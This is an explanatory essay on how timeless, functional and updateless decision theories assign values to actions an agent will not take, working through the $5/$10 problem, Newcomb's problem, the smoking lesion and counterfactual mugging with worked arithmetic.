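# How timeless and updateless decision theories evaluate choices the agent will not make

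## The problem of comparing actions that a fixed rule will not take

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions, given its beliefs and wants. Its standard advice is to take the action with the highest expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent wants it, and an action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable that outcome is if the agent takes the action. AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and computer scientist Wei Dai's updateless decision theory are two attempts to define that "if" when the agent is a program and other parties can work out what it will do.

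The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. Passing after a dull evening of studying is worth 1 to her and failing after one is worth −8, while passing after a fun evening is worth 5 and failing after one is worth −2. The expected value of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and the expected value of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. She studies because 0.1 is higher than −0.6, so her choice depends on the value of an option she doesn't take.

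This seems harmless because the student doesn't know what she will do until she has done the arithmetic. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) remove that ignorance by considering a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment, where the same starting point always leads to the same result. The agent's decision rule, a fixed procedure that turns what it knows into an action, will produce exactly one action. Evaluating any other action requires describing a world in which, as they put it, "a deterministic part of the environment does something it doesn't".

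### Five dollars or ten

In the standard example, an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, uses this case to show how self-knowledge interferes with choosing. Suppose the agent's decision rule leads it to take the $10, and the agent understands its own workings well enough to be certain of this. It is then unclear what value the agent should put on taking the $5, since it knows it will not do so.

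Probability theory defines the probability of a state S given an action A as P(S and A) / P(A), and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes, the definition applies only when P(A) is not zero. Here it is zero:

P(has $5 | takes $5) = P(has $5 and takes $5) / P(takes $5) = 0/0

The value of taking the $5 is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. This is worse than a low value, which would at least give the agent a reason to leave the $5 alone. The agent's beliefs don't narrow the value down, since "if I take the $5, I get $5" and "if I take the $5, I get a million" fit them equally well. The agent is about to make the right choice but has no comparison that justifies it. It also can't safely assume whatever value its logic allows, because some agents that search for proofs about their own actions end up taking the $5.

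People can easily say what would have happened if they had acted differently. Someone holding the $10 will say that if she had taken the $5, she would have $5. This is an action counterfactual, a judgement of what would happen if the agent took a given action, including one it will not take. It differs from a conditional probability, and English uses different wording for the two.

### Two kinds of "if"

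Philosophers usually draw the distinction with a pair of sentences about the assassination of President Kennedy:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes a world in which the first sentence is true and the second false. Kennedy dies as he did, but the killer is a lone fanatic with deeply peculiar reasons, and Oswald is innocent. To assess the first sentence, a listener adds Oswald's innocence to everything else she knows, including the fact that somebody shot the president. To assess the second, on the account in Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, she keeps the world as it was up to Oswald's decision, changes the decision, and works out what would have followed.

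The encyclopedia entry also points out that the first kind of sentence sounds confused once the speaker has denied its "if" clause, as in "I will not take the $5. If I take the $5, I will have $5." The 0/0 is the same confusion in arithmetic. The speaker could instead follow the denial with "If I were to take it, I would have $5," which sounds fine.

Evidential decision theory uses the first kind of "if". It ranks actions by conditional expectation, the expected utility given the news that the agent takes the action, computed by ordinary conditioning. The theory is attractive because it needs only the agent's probabilities and utilities, not an account of causes. It is still used, for example in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which treats learning agents as part of the environment they predict and has them estimate the consequences of their own actions by conditioning.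 But the theory can compare all the options only if the agent gives each one a nonzero probability, so it cannot evaluate taking the $5 for an agent that is certain of taking the $10.

Causal decision theory uses the second kind. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein describe, which draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work, the agent represents its situation as a graph with arrows running from causes to effects. To evaluate an action, the agent sets the action variable directly, cuts the arrows that lead into it, and recomputes everything downstream. Other versions skip the graph and weight each outcome by the probability that it would come about if the agent took the action. None of these versions divides by the probability of the action. If the variable is set to "takes $5", the payoff comes out as $5, however sure the agent is that it won't take the $5.

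That answer is nearly complete for two bills on a table, but it runs into a problem if the laws of nature are deterministic. The actual past then leads to the actual choice, so a world with the same past and a different choice seems to need a breach of the laws. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes two conflicting intuitions about what would have been true had you chosen differently, namely that no law would have failed and that the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. He discusses J. Dmitri Gallow's proposal for keeping both but remains unconvinced. The dispute matters for practical choice when something else in the world depends on the facts that led to the choice.

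### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented such a case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Beforehand, a predictor forecast the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The predictor has an excellent record, and the agent knows all this.

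| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing. Suppose the agent is 95% confident in the forecast whichever way it chooses, and treat utility as money. Given that the agent one-boxes, the million is 95% likely to be there, so the expected payoff is $950,000. Given that it two-boxes, the million is only 5% likely to be there, so the expected payoff is 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the forecast is right more than 50.05% of the time.

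Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing because the predictor has already made its prediction, and intervening on the agent's action does not change what is in the opaque box. If p is the agent's probability that the million is there, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the argument with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to have as much money as possible. She will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty.

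One-boxers reply that they are the ones who leave with a million. Two-boxers answer that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but the ticket did not make them rich. After more than fifty years, neither side has persuaded the other. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, accused evidential decision theory of "an irrational policy of managing the news". Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, says that following causal decision theory means trying to improve the world you are in, while following evidential decision theory means trying to give yourself good news about it.

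Lewis's charge is more persuasive in a case with no predictor. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, and smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10, and the probability of cancer is 80% given that you smoke and 20% given that you don't. The expected value is −7 if you smoke and −2 if you abstain, so applying the evidential theory directly favors abstaining. Yet smoking leaves you better off by 1 whether or not you carry the gene. Some defenders of the theory respond that an agent who already knows her own desires learns nothing more about the gene from her choice, but that reply works only for agents with enough self-knowledge.

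The causal theory has its own problem when the forecast and the choice come from the same computation. Suppose the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's program on the same input. Nobody running that program can collect $1,001,000, because the program would have to give two different outputs for the same input. The causal theory still treats that payoff as possible, because it intervenes only on the physical act. Soares and Fallenstein make the same objection using two identical deterministic agents who must each cooperate or defect. Causal reasoning holds one agent's move constant while varying the other's, although the two moves cannot differ. Timeless and updateless decision theory both start from this objection. They recommend one-boxing here, but do not accept that an action is worth taking because it is good news.

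### Knowing one's own program

This problem may seem to arise only for unusually self-aware agents, because an agent that hasn't yet worked out what it will do can still give each action a nonzero probability and condition on it. Whether it is justified in assigning those probabilities depends on what kind of uncertainty it has about its own action.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a fact that logic or computation already settles. For example, a reader who has not multiplied 4,817 by 263 might reasonably be about 50% sure that the product is more than 1,260,000. She needs no new evidence to find out, only to do the multiplication, which gives 1,266,871. She could not work out how a hidden coin landed just by thinking about it.

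Standard probability theory does not allow her 50%. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Every true statement of arithmetic follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so an ideal Bayesian, whose probabilities obey all the laws of probability, must be as sure of the product as of 1 + 1 = 2.

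"This program, given this input, outputs *take the $10*" is the same sort of fact as the multiplication, even when the program is the agent's own. An ideal Bayesian who knows the text of her program and its input gives that statement probability 1 and gives taking the $5 probability 0. (She could be unsure if she didn't know the input or if the program contained a real coin toss.) The division by zero therefore follows from the usual standard of perfect reasoning, combined with knowledge of one's own program and its input. The reasoning is also circular, because the probabilities she was supposed to use to arrive at the choice already contain it.

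Real agents cannot meet the ideal, because no computable assignment of probabilities can respect all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. Garrabrant and colleagues built a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that have not yet been proved or disproved. It learns, for instance, to give about 10% to the claim that some very distant digit of π is a 7, and it revises such figures as it proves more. An agent that reasons this way could be 30% sure, partway through its deliberation, that its program will output *take the $5*, which would make the division possible. But Garrabrant and colleagues say that the method is not itself a procedure for making decisions. And a probability that exists only because the agent hasn't finished thinking is likely to disappear as the agent gets better at predicting itself.

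The designer of a decision rule for such an agent must specify what the agent supposes when it evaluates an option. It might suppose that it learns it has taken the option, that the act is cut off from its usual causes, or that the computation behind the act has a different output. The designer must also decide what probability, if any, the agent gives to its own choice while it is still choosing. An obvious repair starts from the fact that no physical machine is certain to follow its program. The agent keeps a small probability, perhaps one in a million, that it will do something other than what its decision rule prescribes. The denominator is then no longer zero, and taking the $5 gets a value, but this may be the value of having malfunctioned rather than the value of taking the $5.

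## How timeless decision theory evaluates an action

An agent that isn't certain what it will choose can still misjudge an action it won't take, because it knows how it chooses. Gary Drescher gave an example in the discussion under Yudkowsky's forum post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). An agent can take any of several numbered actions, each worth its own number. It correctly values action 7 at 7, then considers action 6, which is worth 6. It reasons that if it takes action 6, that action must be worth at least 7, because it always takes the best action and already knows of one worth 7.

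The inference is valid, but the agent supposes something false, that it takes action 6, while keeping everything else it knows. Drescher points out that dropping one of those facts removes the contradiction, but the action's calculated value then depends on which fact the agent drops. If the agent drops the fact that action 6 is worth 6, it calculates a value of 7 or more. If it drops the fact that it always picks the best action, it calculates the correct value of 6. Drescher thinks rival decision theories differ in which facts they hold fixed while supposing an action.

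Yudkowsky replied in a second post, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009). His solution is surgery, the operation causal decision theory uses to set a variable and cut the arrows into it. The agent's comparison of the options is one cause of its output. If the agent merely learned that its output was action 6, it could infer that action 6 had ranked highest in the comparison. Someone with amnesia who hears from a trustworthy source that she took action 6 should reason the same way. But if the agent sets its output to action 6 and cuts the link to the comparison, it can't infer anything about the comparison, though it can still reason forward to the act and the payoff of 6.

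Causal decision theory also gets this example right, because it cuts the physical act off from its causes. Timeless decision theory makes the cut further back, at the decision node. That node is a variable representing the output of the agent's computation wherever it runs, whether in the agent, a copy of the agent or a predictor's simulation. Including this variable in the graph therefore requires a justification.

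### Two calculators and one sum

The reason is a rule about causal graphs. Suppose neither of two things causes the other, and you know the full state of everything that could have influenced both. Then, as long as you haven't seen any of their joint effects, learning about one should tell you nothing about the other. For instance, suppose someone sends one copy of a letter to Mars and another to Venus. Opening one envelope tells you what is in the other, unless you had already read the original letter.

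Yudkowsky (2010) describes an apparent exception to the rule in *Timeless Decision Theory*. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are both set to multiply 678 by 987. An observer knows the complete physical state of both machines but hasn't done the multiplication. She hears that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168 and gives each a probability of 50%. Because she already knows the machines' physical state, a graph containing only physical causes treats the two displays as independent. It therefore assigns a 25% probability to the calculator in Mongolia showing 669,186 while the one on Neptune shows 669,168.

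Nobody would bet that way. The observer might pay $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if the calculator in Mongolia shows 669,186, and another $1 for one that pays $10 if the calculator on Neptune shows 669,168. She wouldn't pay ten cents for a ticket that pays $100 if both results appear.

Yudkowsky's remedy is an extra node for the product itself, with an arrow to each display:

Mongolian display = f(product, state of the Mongolian calculator)

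Neptunian display = g(product, state of the Neptunian calculator)

The observer assigns 50% probability to each value of the product, and her uncertainty about both displays comes from her uncertainty about the product. When she sees one display, she infers the product and then the other display. Yudkowsky claims that uncertainty about a computation follows the same rules as uncertainty about an unseen cause, not that numbers physically act on circuits. The node has to stand for a computation with fixed inputs, such as 678 × 987, because multiplication in general has no single output.

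A decision can also be the output of a computation. Yudkowsky imagines Andy, a person whose mind runs as a program. At 7 a.m. experimenters copy him and run the copy through Newcomb's problem, and they put the million in the opaque box only if the copy takes that box alone. At 8 a.m. Andy makes his own choice. An observer who has read all of Andy's code but can't tell what it will output is in the same position as the woman with the calculators. Even after taking into account the common origin of Andy and his copy, she still expects their choices to match. Her graph therefore needs a node for the output of Andy's computation, with one arrow to the copy and one to Andy. Yudkowsky calls such a graph a timeless decision diagram.

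This argument is about what to believe and doesn't yet show how to choose. A causal decision theorist could use the extra node to predict Andy and still perform surgery on her physical act when her own turn came. Yudkowsky accepts that using the diagram doesn't commit anyone to his decision rule. Drescher had made the sharper objection that the theory may simply assume the one-boxing answer it is meant to support if it stipulates that changing one instance of the computation changes all the others.

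Yudkowsky has two further arguments. The first builds on the objection that the causal agent imagines one program giving two outputs for the same input. Yudkowsky adds that the agent can see that such a world is impossible while imagining it. The timeless agent also imagines outputs that its computation will never give, but on his account it doesn't yet know which ones they are. The second argument is that if the timeless agent tried the other action "just once for curiosity", it would get what its calculation had assigned to that action. By contrast, a causal agent that expects a box to be empty, and takes only that box out of curiosity, finds a million dollars in it.

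Causal theorists reply that this is the wrong test. In a proper test, they say, some outside force unknown to the predictor would press the button for the agent, and the agent would then always get $1,000 more with both boxes than with one. Yudkowsky concedes that experience can't settle the dispute, because all the theories agree about the action the agent actually takes. The calculator example shows that the agent can't correctly predict itself and its copies without the node. To justify choosing by surgery on that node, Yudkowsky still has to persuade people that his suppositions are more useful, and his argument is largely that agents who make them end up richer.

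### The procedure

The steps are as follows.

1. The agent draws a graph of its situation. Besides physical causes, the graph has nodes for the outputs of computations whose results the agent doesn't yet know. One of these is the decision node.
2. It conditions on the starting state of its own computation, meaning its code, its beliefs and its wants.
3. It cuts the decision node off from its parents, including the comparison of options that would normally fix its value.
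4. It sets the decision node to one of the options.
5. It recomputes everything downstream: its own act, the acts of any copies, any forecast that depends on the computation, and whatever follows from those. It leaves the rest of the graph alone.
6. It averages the utilities of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, to get the value of that option. It does the same for the other options and outputs the one with the highest value.

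In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky compresses all this into a formula, which in more usual notation reads:

chosen action = argmax over A of Σ U(O) × P(this computation outputs A □→ O | rest of universe)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O, U(O) is the utility of an outcome, and "argmax" picks the action A that makes the sum largest. The boxed arrow means "if … were the case, then … would be the case". Here the agent evaluates this conditional by setting the decision node to A and following the graph's arrows. The words "this computation" make the formula refer to itself, which is harmless because a program can contain a complete description of itself without having already computed its output.

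Evidential decision theory uses P(O | A), which conditions on the action and so requires dividing by P(A). The timeless formula conditions only on the rest of the universe. The agent never divides by the probability of its own output, so the 0/0 in the example of the $5 and $10 bills doesn't arise.

The case of the gene that causes both smoking and cancer shows how steps 2 and 3 differ. At step 2, the agent takes account of its taste for smoking, which is evidence that it has the gene. Step 3 cuts the path from the agent's output back to the gene, so setting the output to "smoke" at step 4 provides no further evidence. The probability of cancer is therefore the same under both options, and the agent smokes because it enjoys smoking.

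### Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor

Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts the output of the agent's computation with probability q, whichever output it is. Arrows run from the decision node to both the agent's act and the forecast. The opaque box is therefore full with probability q if the agent sets the node to "one-box", and with probability 1 − q if it sets the node to "two-box", since the box is then full only if the predictor was wrong.

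Value of one-boxing = q × $1,000,000

Value of two-boxing = (1 − q) × $1,001,000 + q × $1,000 = $1,001,000 − q × $1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher value when q × $2,000,000 is more than $1,001,000, which means q must be above 0.5005. The predictor therefore needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a q of 0.99, which makes one-boxing worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. When q is exactly 0.5, the forecast does not depend on the computation, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more and the timeless agent takes both boxes, as the causal agent does.

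Evidential decision theory has the same threshold, but the evidential agent uses the correlation between its act and the contents of the box, whatever its source. The timeless agent uses the strength of the arrow from its decision node to the forecast. In Newcomb's problem the two numbers are equal because nothing else connects the act with the box.

Evidential and timeless decision theory recommend different choices in a version of the smoking case that uses the numbers from Newcomb's problem. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives them a fatal cancer 99% of the time, while only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and survival is worth $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that renaming the variables in Newcomb's problem gives the probabilities for this case. An evidential agent that looks only at those probabilities has to treat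 the two problems alike, so it one-boxes and refrains from smoking. Timeless decision theory adds a node for the agent's decision, which makes the graphs of the two problems differ. An arrow runs from the node to the forecast, because the predictor models the agent's reasoning, but no arrow runs to the cancer, because the lesion does not model that reasoning. A timeless agent therefore one-boxes and smokes.

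### What the agent expects itself to do

A timeless agent can assign a probability to its own decision. Yudkowsky says that if the predictor runs an exact copy of Andy, anyone who is 60% confident that Andy will one-box, including Andy himself, should be 60% confident that the opaque box is full. Andy can reason about himself with the same diagram an outsider would use. His expected payoff is then 0.6 × $1,000,000 + 0.4 × $1,000 = $600,400.

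Andy's 60% probability of one-boxing gives him an expected payoff of $600,400, but he doesn't use that figure to choose. When he sets the decision node to "one-box", the setting replaces his 60%, the box is full, and the option is worth $1,000,000. When he sets it to "two-box", the box is empty and the option is worth $1,000. Both values would be the same if his forecast had been 5% or 99%, because the ranking depends only on what follows from each setting of the node.

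A causal agent uses the forecast, but in the ordinary problem this doesn't affect its ranking, because two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead whatever the forecast. Yudkowsky therefore adds a third button, which takes both boxes and also places a $100 bet that pays five for one if the opaque box is full. Suppose the predictor has filled the box 63 of the last 100 times, and the causal agent takes 63% as its probability. The bet then looks worth 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215, so the agent presses the third button. But the predictor foresaw that it would take both boxes and left the opaque one empty. To avoid the bet, the agent would have needed to know its decision before making it. A timeless agent doesn't need to, because when it sets its node to "third button", the box is empty in that supposition and the bet loses. It therefore values the button at $900.

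Yudkowsky and Soares take up the obvious objection that an agent who is nearly sure the opaque box is full should take both boxes and collect the extra $1,000. Their example is Fiona, an agent who follows their rule. Fiona sees that agents like her one-box, so she is almost certain that she will one-box, and 99% sure that the opaque box is full. She still doesn't take both boxes, because she evaluates two-boxing by asking what would be the case if her computation had the output "two-box", and in that case the box would probably be empty. This is consistent with her belief that the box is full, because that belief is about her actual situation rather than the hypothetical one in which she two-boxes.

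An evidential agent can't evaluate an action it is certain not to take, so this certainty can make it choose badly. If it is sure that it will take $1 rather than $100, it takes the $1, as it predicted. Fiona's near-certainty is harmless because she would rank the options the same way without it.

### Where the graph comes from

Yudkowsky's 2010 manuscript describes the procedure in words and postpones the formal algorithm because he wants to add some further steps first. These steps are related to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability, a test of whether a choice still looks best supposing the agent has settled on it. A larger gap is the lack of a method for deciding where the arrows from the decision node go, since all of this arithmetic takes the graph as given.

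Exact copies are easy to handle because they can share a node with the agent. A predictor that takes a shortcut can share the node too, as long as the shortcut provably gives the same answer. Yudkowsky's example is the young Gauss, whose teacher told him to add the numbers from 1 to 100 and who saw at once that the total was 5,050. He didn't add the numbers one by one, but his answer had to be the same as if he had.

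A very good but imperfect predictor is harder to model. It might simulate many Andys in rooms with walls of different colors, find that 999 in 1,000 of them one-box, and forecast that the real Andy will too. Its computation isn't Andy's, and the two are not guaranteed to agree. Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's decision node to the forecast and assigns it a probability, which is the q of the calculation above. He points the arrow that way because changing Andy's computation would change the forecast, but changing the forecast would not change Andy. He calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and attributes this to Bayesian networks, which suit physical mechanisms better than mathematical statements that imply one another. The threshold of 0.5005 is therefore exact only once someone has added the arrow and its probability by hand.

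A single arrow can reverse the decision. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe an opponent who makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. Each player must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. If the graph has an arrow from the agent's decision node to the opponent's move, the values are:

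Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The agent cooperates. If the arrow is missing, the opponent cooperates with some fixed probability p. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the agent defects.

Here the arrow follows from the description of the opponent. In general the agent would have to find it, and Soares and Fallenstein see two obstacles. First, the agent has to recognize its own algorithm in the physical world, where it may be written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. Second, it has to work out how a change in one algorithm's output affects other algorithms that never refer to it, such as the reasoning of someone who has only a rough idea of how the agent thinks. They know of no clear definition of what it means for one logical fact to "affect" another.

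Wei Dai had raised a similar difficulty in 2009, in the discussion under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He said that nobody knew how to assign a probability to an unsolved mathematical statement, let alone how to represent the correlation between two agents who are neither identical nor provably equivalent. Yudkowsky replied that people use this kind of uncertainty all the time, apparently to good effect, but agreed that he had no formal theory of it, only "a few simple logical inferences" that he had added to causal graphs. The later method of Garrabrant and colleagues partly answers Dai's complaint about probabilities, but it doesn't supply the arrows for the causal graphs.

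### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the approach in 2017 under the name functional decision theory, and this time they gave an equation for the whole rule:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution, G its graph, x what it has observed and V the utility it ends up with. E is the expected value, and "do" is Pearl's notation for surgery. The FDT inside the brackets is the decision node, a variable in the agent's model that represents the output of this same rule on the same inputs. The core of timeless decision theory is unchanged.

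The relation that the arrows represent is now called subjunctive dependence. Two systems subjunctively depend on a function when both compute it, as the two calculators do. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. For example, if a calculator in Paris had displayed something else, a scribe copying down its display would have written something else. Coincidental similarities don't count as subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the one in Paris had been green.

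Yudkowsky and Soares use this relation to place their theory between the two older ones. In their view, an evidential agent preserves too many correlations when it imagines acting differently, including the one between smoking and the lesion, while a causal agent preserves too few and so imagines a perfect predictor making a mistake. The three theories agree whenever the act causes everything that correlates with it, apart from the decision function itself. This is true of most everyday choices, such as whether to study for an exam.

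In the 2017 version, an observation changes which node a functional agent operates on, whereas a causal agent conditions on what it sees. After seeing x, the functional agent sets the output of its rule for the input x. This is why it pays its rescuer in the Parfit's hitchhiker problem, even once it is safe.

Separate nodes also help with agents that can't inspect their own desires, a case that Yudkowsky, in his reply to Drescher, had excluded from timeless decision theory as he then formulated it. Suppose Fiona doesn't know whether she has the lesion, and so doesn't know whether she is running the version of the rule that likes smoking or the version that doesn't. Her graph contains a node for each. The version that likes smoking sets its own node, which controls her act only if she has the lesion. If p is the probability that she has it, the expected value of setting that node to smoke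 is p × $1,000 higher than that of setting it not to smoke. Her probability of having the lesion is the same under both settings.

Someone still has to supply the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operation that takes any logical statement and returns the world as it would be if that statement were true, but they didn't know how to define one. Pearl had explained how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, but they knew of no equivalent for subjunctive dependence. They call finding one "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory. They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. This comparison helps them less than it seems to, because a mathematician working from an unproved conjecture doesn't know that it is false, while Fiona is almost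 certain that her rule does not output "two-box".

They also mention a version without surgery, in which the agent would condition on its decision function having a given output. That version would need conditional probabilities that still make sense when the condition is a false statement of logic, and they had no definition of those. The denominator would again be zero, but it would be the probability of an output instead of an act.

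## How updateless decision theory evaluates an action

In the first version of updateless decision theory, Wei Dai evaluates an action by asking what would follow if the agent's program, given its input, returned one output and not another. This uses neither a causal graph nor surgery. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a program that can read its own code and has to choose an output. The program can't find the answer by running itself, because the question is what its code should be. Dai developed the theory before Yudkowsky had published the details of timeless decision theory, combining ideas from forum discussions with some of his own.

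### The design

The design has these parts:

- S is the agent's program.
- X is its input, a string of bits containing all its memories and sensory data.
- Y is a possible output. Choosing an output amounts to choosing an action.
- W1, W2, W3 and so on are world-programs. Each is a program the agent cares about, such as a description of a possible universe with S running somewhere inside it.
- E1, E2, E3 and so on are execution histories. E1 is a full record of what happens when W1 runs, E2 of what happens when W2 runs, and so on.
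- U gives the utility of a list of histories, with one history for each world-program.
- P_Y gives the probability of each such list, supposing that S returns Y on input X.

S computes an expected utility for every possible output and returns the output with the highest one:

chosen output = argmax over Y of Σ P_Y(E1, E2, …) × U(E1, E2, …)

The sum runs over all possible lists of histories. To determine what an output would change, the agent looks through the world-programs for the places where they run S on input X. It also looks for programs whose behavior is logically tied to S, such as one that always gives the same answer as S or one that returns only the first bit of S's answer. A predictor's model of the agent can be such a program, so these logical ties serve the same purpose as the decision node in timeless decision theory.

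The problem of the $5 and $10 bills needs only one world-program, which runs S and gives the agent whichever bill S returns. The history ends with the agent holding $10 if S returns "take the $10" and $5 if S returns "take the $5", so S returns "take the $10".

The agent's probability of taking the $5 appears nowhere in this calculation. The supposed output is a label on the distribution, and each label has its own distribution. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, makes this explicit by writing the probability as M(X, Y, E), where E is a list of histories, and requiring that

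Σ M(X, Y, E) = 1 for every X and every Y,

where the sum runs over E. An output that the agent is almost certain to avoid therefore has a complete distribution, just like the output it will choose. The agent never multiplies or divides by the probability that S returns Y. Its guesses about what it would do on *other* inputs can still affect M, a complication that Dai later addressed by having the agent choose a whole policy at once.

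### The mathematical intuition subroutine

The formula requires P_Y, which Dai leaves to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", a component that forms beliefs about the likely consequences of each output. The agent needs this subroutine because it can't work out every logical consequence of its choice. Dai specifies what the subroutine must produce but not how.

The omission matters most for outputs that the agent can rule out. A powerful enough subroutine might prove that S doesn't return "take the $5", but the formula still requires a distribution for that output. Ordinary conditioning would again give 0/0, and the formalism doesn't supply another method. McAllister points out that it also doesn't specify how much of the world-programs' source code the subroutine can access.

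A badly chosen subroutine can also make mistakes that the agent never discovers. Suppose it correctly predicts that taking the $5 leads to having $5, but wrongly predicts that taking the $10 leads to having nothing. Its distributions add up to 1, as McAllister requires. The agent takes the $5, receives $5 as predicted, and sees no sign of an error. Vladimir Nesov, who took part in the discussions that led to the theory, pointed out more generally that a suitable choice of mathematical intuition can make an updateless agent take any available action, including the worst. Showing that some updateless agent solves a problem therefore achieves little unless there is an independent reason for the probabilities its subroutine assigns.

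One possible safeguard is to require correct predictions about the output the agent actually gives, but the agent that takes the $5 passes that test. A stricter test would replace the running agent's output with another and check the subroutine's prediction against what happened next. This would expose the mistake about the $10. In Newcomb's problem, however, replacing the output of one run would leave the predictor's copy unchanged, so the test would require the same predictions that causal decision theory makes, and the agent would take both boxes. To favor one-boxing, the test would have to change every run of the program together, which would first have to be defined for a predictor that isn't an exact copy.

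In the comments on his post, Dai said the proposal had "huge gaps that need to be filled". He was also unsure whether maximizing expected utility is the right way to handle mathematical uncertainty, and called that part of the design a temporary placeholder.

### Choosing without updating

Dai's agent is called "updateless" because it keeps the weights it initially gave to each world after it receives the input X. It uses X only to find where its output makes a difference. An ordinary Bayesian who receives new evidence instead gives probability zero to every world that conflicts with it, then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

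In most situations this leads to the same choice. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.2 to worlds in which it receives X and 0.8 to worlds in which it doesn't, and its output on X changes nothing in the second group. The value of an output Y is then

0.2 × (value of Y in worlds where the agent receives X) + 0.8 × (a number that is the same for every Y).

The second term can't affect the ranking of the outputs. A Bayesian would drop it and change the 0.2 to 1, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

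Dai's illustration uses an urn with five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, S receives the list of colors drawn so far and returns a probability that the next ball is red. Its score for the draw is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the color that came up, so a confident mistake lowers its score more than a hesitant one. S tries to maximize its average score over all possible orders of the balls.

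Consider what S should return after a single red ball. This output matters only in the half of the orders that begin with red, and in 4/9 of those the second ball is also red. Returning the probability p therefore contributes

1/2 × [4/9 × log p + 5/9 × log(1 − p)]

to the average score. The expression is largest when p is 4/9, which is also the answer a Bayesian gets by updating on the first ball. If the second ball is red too, both methods give 3/8 for the third. Updating would replace the 1/2 at the front with 1, but that doesn't change the best value of p.

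### Counterfactual mugging

Updating does make a difference when the agent's output on X has effects in a world where it never receives X. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, constructed a case of this kind. A predictor whom the agent knows to be honest tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The agent hears about the arrangement only after the coin has landed heads, and it will never meet the predictor again. (Nesov has the predictor ask for the money after tails. The version with heads is Dai's.)

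Dai writes this as a world-program in which the agent starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, the program runs S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "pay". If it lands tails, the program runs the predictor's model of what S would return on the input "heads" and adds $10,000 if the model returns "pay". S's output on "heads" therefore affects the agent's balance in both cases.

Let q be the probability that the predictor correctly forecasts S's output, whichever output it is, and treat utility as money.

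| Output on "heads" | Balance after heads | Expected balance after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $100 + q × $10,000 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 + (1 − q) × $10,000 |

The agent still gives each side of the coin a weight of 0.5, even though it has seen heads. The two outputs are worth:

Pay: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × ($100 + q × $10,000) = $50 + q × $5,000

Refuse: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × ($100 + (1 − q) × $10,000) = $5,100 − q × $5,000

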